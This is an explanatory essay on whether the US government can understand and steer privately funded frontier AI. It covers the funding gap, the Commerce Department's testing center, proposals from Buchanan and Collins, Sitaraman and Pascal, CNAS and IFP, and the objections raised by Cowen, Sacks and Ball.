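# Can a government steer frontier AI it did not fund? Evidence from the United States

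## Who pays for frontier AI, and which US agencies deal with it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of the companies that develop them. Those companies are private in the United States, and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They raise or earn the money for their own models, hire their own researchers and mostly decide for themselves what to build next. By contrast, the US government paid for several earlier technologies, including the first nuclear weapons, early satellites and the network that grew into the internet, largely out of defence budgets. Its officials could follow that work while engineers were still finding out what was possible.

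The US government did not fund the development of frontier AI, so its officials start as outsiders. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much that matters. Ben Buchanan, the special adviser for AI in the Biden White House, thinks the lack of government funding leaves a serious gap. Others point out that federal officials crash-test cars without having paid for their development.

### How developers make a frontier model

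A large AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called model weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the network, has it predict each next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the network can produce fluent text and much else. In a second round of training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers also use this round to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

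The abilities a model gains in training are stored in its weights, not in written rules, so even the people who trained it have to test it to find out what it can do. This is one reason a government cannot assess a model simply by asking for its design.

Training takes computing power, or "compute", from thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres and running for weeks or months. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes more of the same chips. The weights are just a large file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

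What a developer does with that file greatly affects how much say a government can have over the model. Most leading US companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website, an app or a connection for other companies' software. They can then watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, notes that anyone with enough technical skill can also remove the model's safeguards.

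A company can also choose not to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Companies may keep using such models internally. CNAS counts this among the harder cases for governments, since internal use can hide risks that customers or reporters might otherwise notice.

### Why private money could pay for it

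CNAS compares AI with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to run power plants. In AI, the private sector has led from an early stage, while people are still discovering the technology's capabilities and risks.

Private investors fund frontier AI mainly because it had paying customers early. A general-purpose model can write software for a bank, answer a shop's customers and help a student with an essay, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many markets, whereas a nuclear weapon has one lawful buyer. OpenAI was selling access to its models in 2020 and launched a monthly ChatGPT subscription in early 2023, so investors could see demand before they paid for the next, more expensive model.

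It also helped that some of the backers were already among the richest companies in history. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year, according to the *Fortune* article *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company with that income can invest in data centres years before they pay off, which mainly governments used to do.

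Chip companies have made a great deal of money from the boom, but CNAS considers the route to profit still uncertain for companies that sell models and applications, even though they have paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, each spent more on buildings, equipment and other investments in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Private capital has been able to pay for frontier AI so far, but whether it can do so indefinitely depends on future sales.

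The Pentagon paid for AI research for decades before the present boom, and it buys AI now. But for comparing AI with older technologies, the important question is whether its funding was defence-led, meaning that military or intelligence agencies paid for most of its early development or were its main early buyers. Frontier AI meets neither condition. The Pentagon did not pay for the training of today's frontier models, and consumers and businesses were buying them in large numbers before the armed forces were. CNAS lists government as one of four markets that AI companies now pursue, along with businesses, consumers and the companies' own internal use.

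### $740 billion and $10 million

The Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the Center), evaluates frontier models for the US government and is a useful point of comparison for the amounts involved.

Quiroz-Gutierrez gives planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of up to about $740 billion. The Center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The four companies' planned spending is therefore up to about 74,000 times the Center's annual budget.

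The $740 billion is the top of a range. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running tally of these plans, puts the four companies' guidance at $720–740 billion. That is after Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, or 500 times the Center's annual funding, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

The ratio does not show that the government cannot keep up. Most of the money buys data centres and the chips inside them. Much of that equipment will serve ordinary cloud customers, online shops and advertising systems, and it will last for years, whereas the Center's budget covers one year. The four companies also exclude Anthropic and OpenAI, frontier developers that rent much of their computing power from companies in the group.

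Testing a model costs far less than building one. A tester needs access to the finished model, skilled staff and enough computing power to run the experiments, but the developer has already paid for the training. Britain offers rough evidence of this. The Associated Press puts the budget of the Center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), near $80 million, about eight times the Center's own. The four companies plan to spend some 9,000 times the British figure, yet UK AISI tests leading American models and has done so jointly with the Center, according to the news list kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

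The comparison also leaves out all of the government except one small office. The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which is more than the four companies' combined plans. Congress could multiply the Center's budget by ten with little effect on total federal spending. The ratio does show that the government would have to commit far more money to build its own frontier models than to examine other people's.

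### Understanding is one thing, steering another

Government capacity, in the full sense, requires two separate abilities that arguments about government and AI often conflate. The first is understanding the technology, including what it can do and where it is going. The second is steering it by changing what its developers do, through a policy lever such as a law, an order, a contract or even a request.

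Defence-led funding tended to give the government both information about a project and control over it. An official who pays for a project reads the progress reports and can refuse the next instalment. When the money comes from elsewhere, the government can have one without the other.

GLM-5.2 is an example of a model that the US government could understand but not steer. The Center completed its assessment, which NIST lists among its news, after Z.ai, a Chinese company, had made the model's weights public. The Center's staff could warn American users, which has some value, but they could not undo the release.

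A government can also steer AI without understanding it. An official can stop a shipment of advanced chips knowing little more than how fast the chips are and who wants them, which leaves the buyer with less computing power to train models. Such blunt measures can work, but they can also hit the wrong target, because an official who does not know what a model can do has trouble telling a dangerous one from a harmless one.

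Much of what the government knows about unreleased models depends on the companies' consent. If a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes, officials may hesitate to use what they learn against it. A government that holds back to keep its access may therefore be well informed without gaining much power.

### The agencies and their names

Responsibility for frontier AI in the US is spread across departments that Congress and past presidents set up for other purposes, and no single agency is in charge. Two of the relevant offices are in the Commerce Department.

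The Center is one of them. It belongs to NIST, a standards body with no tradition of enforcement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its present duties are to act as the industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Some of this is pre-release testing, in which government staff evaluate a model before the public can use it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, shows that companies take part by choice. The Center has offices in San Francisco, close to the developers, and in Washington.

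The other Commerce office is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides what sensitive goods and technology may leave the country. It licenses exports of advanced AI chips, which is one of the few ways the government can affect a model before it is trained.

The Center has had three names in three years, which can make older documents confusing. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In autumn 2026 it took its current name, abbreviated CAISSI, with a second S. Testing before release has relied on voluntary cooperation under all three names.

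In the latest change, President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 (the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026) directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the order sets no such threshold. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A simple program that recommends films would probably qualify. Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that announces a "flagship effort on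 Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" further down. The order does not apply to statutes, which keep the old wording.

Secret work falls largely to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US military department (the Pentagon), intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, which gives it expertise in hacking that a standards body lacks. The Pentagon itself matters mainly as a customer that can award contracts and exclude suppliers. It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. That analysis deals with another executive order, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and gives some idea of how the work is divided. Among its first tasks, due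 within 30 days, the order made the Pentagon responsible for securing its own information systems and a separate committee responsible for securing national security systems.

The Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design and maintain America's nuclear weapons, have supercomputers, classified facilities and staff who know which pieces of weapons knowledge are actually dangerous. These resources also support the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which the White House introduced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025).

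Two White House offices try to coordinate all this. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates policy on computer security. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited both men to help manage the Center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site The Information. The article also reports that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

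In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the test results, while others expect the Center to gain standing and perhaps money. The head of NIST was filling in as the Center's director at the time.

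## The case that government must fund or build AI to understand and steer it

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in late 2025 that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector (*Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*). With nuclear weapons and space, he said, companies may have done the work, but "the government's cutting the check".

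The word "almost" matters because Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, accept that AI has roots in publicly funded science and still benefits from it. They say only that private companies have scaled AI up. (Tantum Collins handled technology at Biden's National Security Council.) Their comparison with the railroad is less exact, because telephones, electric light and cars came later and also came mostly from private inventors and companies. The claim works better for the period since about 1940, which is when all the publicly funded technologies they list emerged.

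### What a paying government could learn and demand

The case begins with the claim that officials learn about a technology by paying for it. Officials who fund a satellite have to decide what to order and whether the contractor is on track, which teaches them about satellites. Buchanan's example is the early Cold War, when the United States created new agencies to put its own spy satellites into orbit and work out what the Soviet Union was doing in space. He thinks the intelligence agencies need a change of that size to deal with AI, though perhaps not a new agency.

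A government that pays for research can also set conditions on it, and Buchanan and Collins worry most about the missing conditions on secrecy. AI companies work hard to find algorithmic tricks that get more out of the same chips. These tricks would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips. Buchanan and Collins think companies probably guard them far less well than earlier generations guarded atomic and space secrets, "simply because the government has been largely uninvolved in their development". They point to the Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in March 2024 for allegedly passing chip designs to China.

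An agency that commissions a technology can also have it designed for its own use from the start, whereas with AI it has to adapt a product that a company made for other people. As a warning, Buchanan cites the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany learned to use properly in the Second. He told ChinaTalk that AI needs its own Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the US Navy.

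This matters more when officials must decide quickly. Buchanan and Collins say that if a single malicious user could make a deadly new pathogen with an AI model, the government would have to consider sweeping limits on AI development and use, even if these slowed innovation. Officials who had funded the work for years would already know something about it, but today's officials would have to make a fast decision about a technology the government is "not inventing and about which it knows worryingly little".

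That last point is the strongest part of the argument, because nobody can hire and train a team of experts in the middle of a crisis. But some of the ignorance Buchanan describes had little to do with funding. He told ChinaTalk that for almost his whole time in the White House, staff could not use the new AI tools that the public could try at home on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Changing the computer rules would have fixed that at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model.

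Staffing was a separate problem. Buchanan recalls that the administration hired probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. In their essay, he and Collins put the number of AI experts in the hundreds and write that many had since left or lost their jobs.

### Electricity and visas in return for cooperation

Buchanan and Collins do not ask the government to pay for frontier models. They think private capital has done that well, and call this "wonderful for taxpayers". Under their "grand bargain", the government would offer companies other things they need and in return get some of what it would have had if it had paid for the models.

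The first is electricity. The essay cites an estimate by Anthropic that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. Companies would pay for the new supply, and the government would speed up permits and grid connections. The second is immigration. A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The two men object to measures such as the $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visa applications that the Trump administration announced in September 2025. The government would also help companies guard against foreign spies by sharing intelligence on hacking attempts, helping to vet recruits from abroad and advising on security.

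In exchange, companies would make sure officials understood their work and lend technical experts to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt frontier models. They would put more time and money into voluntary testing with the Center. Any company working directly with the government on national security would have to meet strict security standards, much as other defence contractors do. The government would then regain, at least over those companies, some of the control over secrecy that it had when it paid for the work.

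The bargain has no obvious means of enforcement. The essay names no penalty for a company that gets its power lines and then stops explaining its models to officials, and it concedes that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy". The bargain would probably improve the government's understanding of AI more than its ability to steer it.

Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, as he discloses in both the essay and the interview. Much of what the government would offer in the bargain is help that AI companies want anyway. This is a good reason to judge the case for more power stations separately from the case that officials know too little, since the second could be right even if the first were wrong.

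Buchanan and Collins offer the American railroads of the 1800s as a model for this. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government organised permits and set safety rules for things such as track gauges, air brakes and the coupling of cars. The model is awkward for people worried about speed, because Congress first required air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, more than sixty years after the first American lines opened.

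### Learning by building

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, want the government to do much more of the work itself. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes that the government own and run data centres, develop its own models and hire the staff for both, alongside private industry. The two would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities, for example by stopping a cloud provider from favouring some customers over others.

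Sitaraman and Pascal argue, in part, that an agency that contracts out its technology doesn't keep the knowledge gained in building it. The contractor's engineers learn from their mistakes and take that knowledge with them when the contract ends. The agency then knows less about what to ask for next time and depends more on its previous contractor. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the failed launch of the federal health insurance website as a warning. An agency with its own engineers could tell whether a bid was realistic, and could threaten to do the job itself if the price was too high.

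A government with its own AI models would also be harder to pressure. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk, who withheld his company's Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack, and ask whether one person should be able to undercut US policy in a war. No AI executive could put such a government in the same position.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that companies underinvest in safety research because the benefits go to everyone, so the government should be at the cutting edge of it, which requires the means to build frontier models. They do not explain why testing other people's models would not be enough, but one good reason is that a researcher who controls the training can change the data, train again and see whether a dangerous behaviour disappears. An outside tester usually gets only the finished model. If a model did turn out to be extremely dangerous, Sitaraman and Pascal would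 also prefer that publicly accountable staff in a classified facility encounter it before anyone with a product to sell.

Harvard's Ash Center also calls for the government to recruit technical staff who can create, evaluate and deploy public AI. Pascal is a senior fellow there, so its support is hardly independent.

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, makes the most detailed attack on the proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He says the proposal's biggest problem is staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public employees to be "more affordable" because those employees believe in the mission, an expectation Lockwood calls absurd. He says the government would have to pay its best AI engineers more than the president, and many would still leave because agencies move by consensus and do little about poor performers.

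He is just as dismissive of the government training frontier models for safety research, which he calls "not tractable, full stop" because the government would have to compete with the largest AI companies in the world. Even a finished government data centre, unlike a private one, could sit idle for days or weeks whenever Congress failed to pass a budget.

Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate the objection that public AI would cost too much and move too slowly. They respond that the government managed the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and Operation Warp Speed, which hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, but they do not estimate what public AI would cost. Lockwood replies that the government has been a great innovator where there was no commercial interest, as with the moon, and that AI is already part of profitable products. A public AI programme would have to outbid a dozen rich companies,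 which Apollo's managers did not. Warp Speed is a better example for Sitaraman and Pascal because drug companies expected to sell vaccines, but the government paid those companies rather than setting up a rival.

Lockwood is less convincing on outsourcing. He asks how the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation could have provided national supercomputers through contractors for decades if contracting out makes the government lose knowledge. But contractors run laboratories such as Oak Ridge for the government, and their staff know a lot about supercomputers because they operate them every day. This supports Sitaraman and Pascal's point that people learn by doing, though it weakens their claim that the government must own every layer.

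Lockwood also disagrees with Buchanan and Collins about secrecy. He says that companies protect the sites where they train frontier models at least as well as the government protects classified data centres. Buchanan and Collins think the companies' secrets are probably much less safe than those of the atomic age. Neither side offers a direct comparison. Government control did not guarantee secrecy in the atomic age, since Soviet spies got the design of the bomb out of Los Alamos while the US Army ran the Manhattan Project.

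Government researchers can also get hands-on experience by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights, then looking inside it and retraining it, without paying for the original training. Sitaraman and Pascal deliberately leave this option out of their paper. The researchers would not see how the developer made the model, and most leading American models would be off limits. Still, a small team could learn a good deal, and Lockwood's objection to competing at the frontier would not apply.

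The label "public AI" can also cover programmes that teach officials very little. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes later work by Sitaraman and Karun Parek that uses case studies from nine countries to identify four types of programme, from outsourced provision to full public options. A government that rents private computing power and gives it to universities may greatly help science, but its own staff may not learn any more about frontier models.

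### Was it the money?

In the cases Buchanan has in mind, the government usually both paid for the technology and was its only customer, or nearly so. A company that makes spy satellites for a single buyer has to show that buyer the design, let its inspectors in and make the changes they want, because it has nowhere else to sell. Buchanan and Collins say that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use. That left the government to pay and the companies with no other buyer, so we cannot tell from these cases alone whether funding the technology or being almost the only customer gave officials their knowledge and control.

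If the government's influence came from its funding, Congress could get a similar result now by giving AI developers grants with conditions attached. If it came from being the only customer, the same grants would achieve much less, because a developer that disliked the conditions could turn down the money and go back to its investors. Frontier AI companies have many other customers, and no plausible grant would change that.

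A third possibility is that officials learned by taking part. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's research agency set the research agenda for the early internet and federal agencies defined its protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. "The state was not just a funder," writes Kim, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. On this account, a government that only provided money would have learned little.

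Buchanan's experience suggests that a government can fund AI research and still not understand the technology. He told ChinaTalk that if you raise AI with people at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, many will answer that they have done AI for a long time and funded a lot of the research in the 1980s. He thinks they are missing how much the technology has changed since. That earlier funding seems to have made some of them overconfident about their grasp of current AI.

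It also suggests that a government can understand AI without having paid for it. When Buchanan and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021, they were already convinced that computing power would drive AI progress. Some of their evidence was public. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic had measured how AI performance improved with more computing power, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 the same year. The group pushed through limits on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They had seen where the technology was going, though they got some technical details wrong. Buchanan says they should have used a better measure of chip performance from the start and restricted advanced memory chips sooner.

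This is one success, described by a man who helped achieve it. It relied on companies publishing their research, and a company that doesn't publish its results is harder to follow from outside.

The government can demand information without buying anything. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies hand over the results of their safety tests. Buchanan says one chief executive estimated that complying took about one employee-day a year. The requirement was a substitute for the progress reports a funder would receive, but it depended on the president's support, and Trump has since revoked it.

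### What the developers themselves do not know

Kim doubts an assumption behind the argument so far, that the companies have a full understanding of frontier AI for officials to obtain. She writes that the companies "do not fully understand AI's capabilities either", and that they make their models bigger, see what emerges and adjust. She gives no examples from inside the companies, but her description fits the way training works.

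If she is right, funding would have helped a government less than it seems. Even if it had paid for every frontier model, its progress reports would have come from people who were partly guessing.

Developers still know far more about their systems than outsiders do, even though officials may hear that "nobody understands these systems". Developers see the test results first, and they know about failed training runs, unreleased versions and what they plan to build next.

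On some subjects, though, the government knows more than AI companies do. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it has expertise in biology that the companies lack, and that the companies said so themselves. They wanted help, which was one reason the administration set up what is now the Center. The Center later worked with the Energy Department and Anthropic to assess whether frontier models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. The company had the model and the government had people who could judge its answers, so neither could have done the assessment well alone. The government did not need to have funded the model to take part.

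The developers' ignorance of what their models can do can also be an argument for the government to build its own. If a model's abilities can be discovered only through experiments, whoever can run the most experiments will learn the most, and a government with its own model could run as many as it liked. But it would mainly learn about that model. A company's model, with different training data and safeguards, might fail in other ways, so officials who wanted to understand the products people use would still need access to them.

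Kim herself does not conclude that the government should fund or build AI. Her example is genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe before it went on sale. They did this without trying to keep up with the biotechnology companies or setting up competing research programmes. A regulator that requires developers to show that their products are safe does not need to predict where the technology is going, but does need staff who can tell good evidence of safety from bad.

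## The case that government can manage without funding AI

The US government has regulated air safety for about a century without owning the airlines. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, uses aviation to show that safety rules can help an industry. Early aviation companies asked for federal standards because they expected them to increase public trust in flying. A 1978 law did away with the board that controlled fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. Egan and colleagues admit the comparison is imperfect, since aircraft do one job and fail visibly, while AI does many jobs and its risks are more speculative.

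Their report supports the view that access to the models, a small expert staff and legal authority can replace funding. Others doubt that government should have much of a role in AI development, whether as a funder or regulator.

### Three capacities

Egan and colleagues think the government needs three capacities: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

Situational awareness is the ability to spot new AI capabilities as they emerge and work out what they mean for national security. The government needs developers to share information and its own staff to interpret it. The main benefit is more time to prepare. If officials learn that models are about to make cyberattacks much easier, much of the response has little to do with AI, because power companies and hospitals have to strengthen their own defences. Testing the best American models also gives warning of what other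 models may soon be able to do, since frontier abilities have tended to appear soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or downloadable models.

To build this capacity, Egan and colleagues want Congress to give the Center $59.2 million a year and to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Existing whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. Egan and colleagues would keep disclosure voluntary for now, but have the White House prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case companies stop cooperating. That plan would need a legal basis, and the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand test results, lapsed in September 2025. Congress had not renewed it by November 1.

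Policy agility is the ability to change the rules quickly when officials see a problem coming. A typical federal regulation takes two to three years. The Trump administration took 180 days just to produce its AI Action Plan, a strategy released in July 2025, and in that time the length of the software tasks AI models could complete nearly tripled.

Egan and colleagues propose a standing group, led by the White House's science and national security staff, to write policy playbooks in advance. The playbooks would set out which powers the government could use if, for example, a model could automate a catastrophic cyberattack, and how to get the matter to the right decision-makers. The group would also report regularly to Congress, which would have to grant any missing powers. The playbooks would need updating, and the precedent is poor. The government's plan for major cyber incidents, first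 published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong and to learn from it. An AI-related crisis could hit power supplies, banks and national defence at once, and no single agency covers all three. Egan and colleagues recommend that agencies and AI companies hold joint exercises, that the companies be included in a planned network for sharing warnings, and that a formal review follow each serious incident.

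They argue that preparation would protect the industry as well as the public. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but after that accident and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. The AI industry might suffer a similar backlash if it had one frightening accident and no credible regulator.

### The price of an expert staff

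The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has worked out in more detail what the staff would cost. IFP starts from spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Although the government had had more than a year of warning, the White House set up a task force in a hurry, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

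Congress now gives the Center $10 million. IFP estimates that the Center could run basic tests and write basic standards for $26 million a year. For $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter, it could do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it.

The largest item in the bigger budget is $24.6 million for designing tests and standards. Another $13.7 million would go to tracking AI progress and running the tests. Testing is laborious because testers have to try different set-ups to find out the most a model can do, then read through hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check, for example, whether it solved a problem properly or just tried every possible answer.

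IFP wants the government to do this work because companies have little reason to answer some of the questions that matter most to officials. One is whether AI systems already running on classified networks have flaws an attacker could exploit. Another is how capable a downloadable model can become before it makes biological weapons too easy to develop.

Even the larger budget would not oblige any company to hand over a model, so money for experts cannot replace legal authority.

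### Control without ownership

Proponents of "soft nationalization" expect Washington to use its authority to gain control of frontier AI one measure at a time as its security fears grow. They are responding to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in 2024 that the government would absorb frontier AI into something like a new Manhattan Project. Washington might begin by monitoring developers' work and setting cybersecurity rules. Later it could vet their customers, limit their computing power, classify some of their research or stop key employees from working for rival countries. Proponents present this as a forecast and do not recommend any of these measures.

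Supporters of this view argue that a government can control an AI laboratory without owning it, and that it wants only some kinds of control. Officials may care a great deal about who can use a model to attack a power station, and very little about how a bank uses it to answer emails. Ownership would make them responsible for both. It would also be hard to arrange, because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI into the rest of their businesses.

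Critics reply that these obstacles would shrink if officials came to see AI as a threat to civilisation. The government might then take over the companies outright, or use so many of its other powers over them that the effect would be nearly the same. Piecemeal control would also pose a democratic problem, because each step could look modest and Congress might never vote on the steps as a whole.

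Part-ownership is one of the stronger tools a government can use to steer AI. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, quotes Trump as saying in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics.

The essay *Radical Optionality* suggests a more cautious course, in which a government avoids overregulating now but acquires the information and legal powers it would need to regulate well later. Egan and colleagues want something similar. This approach relies on officials to hold considerable powers and not use them until they have good reason.

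### Leaving development to the companies

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is much less willing to rely on that. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published in The Free Press on March 15, 2026, opposes both nationalising AI and slowing it down.

Part of Cowen's case against nationalisation is that governments would be bad at developing AI. According to TBPN Digest's summary (2026), also called *How to lose the AI arms race*, he accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb. But private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. The best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. He thinks nationalisation would ruin the companies behind the progress and give the lead to America's competitors.

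An older argument, which the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous, is that useful knowledge is scattered among too many people for a central office to collect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI today with the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if the government had picked Yahoo or MySpace to invest in. This is a good reason for officials not to pick the winning company, but a weaker objection to testing, since a tester can examine whatever models the market produces.

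AI may also change too fast for laws to keep up. In a second column from March, excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen says an AI law from 2024 would already be badly out of date. Few outsiders worried in 2024 about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but by 2026 agents were the main worry.

Policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many proposed rules apply only to models above a fixed threshold. Developers then found that extra training could teach an existing model to reason much better, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would also cover systems the company never releases.

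Egan and colleagues also complain that government is slow, but conclude that it should learn to move faster. Cowen has little hope that Congress will, and says it "simply isn't up to the job".

### David Sacks and the 90-day window

In May 2026, David Sacks put similar objections to the president. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until late March. On May 21, after a call from Sacks, Trump called off the signing of an executive order a few hours before the ceremony. Under the order, developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

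According to Politico reporting cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks feared that the review might effectively become a licence and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*), so he was objecting to what the scheme might become.

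Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the draft, agree that it had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its model later than one that did not. The Center might also have struggled to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

The length of the review seems to have mattered a good deal to Sacks. Trump signed a revised order on June 2 with a 30-day window. Sacks had secured that window, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him calling the change "a game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

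In August, Sacks attacked the broader idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would have to wait for approval while China accepted no such limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on identifying AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because a labelling rule does not delay a release. But since 2023 China has also made companies register many public chatbots with its internet regulator, so its developers face a queue too.

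Sacks accuses Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and spare smaller ones. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Sacks invests in technology companies and Amodei runs one.

### Auditors instead of a regulator

In September, Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". CBS News summed up his position in the title *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Like Sacks, Ball dislikes the idea of a central regulator, but he wants someone outside an AI company to check its work.

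Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to audit AI developers. A developer could volunteer for an audit, which would check whether it met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. A developer that stayed out could still be sued, as it can now.

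The auditors would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking that developers comply. Ball wants to find out which approach is best by trying several. This applies the argument about scattered knowledge to regulation. It also suits an industry with only a few frontier developers, which Ball thinks the government can keep track of without hugely increasing its staff.

Developers might choose the most lenient auditor, and Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". His plan would reduce the need for government expertise, but the government would still need people who could tell a strict auditor from a lax one.

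Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* also concedes that, although private bodies can supply technical skill, only a government can give the public a say in which risks to accept. The concession carries some weight because Fathom is sympathetic to private auditing, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

The Trump administration has considered letting the industry do more of its own oversight. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers. An outside auditor would probably find it easier to be strict than a body run by the companies it oversees.

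### When disclosure becomes expensive

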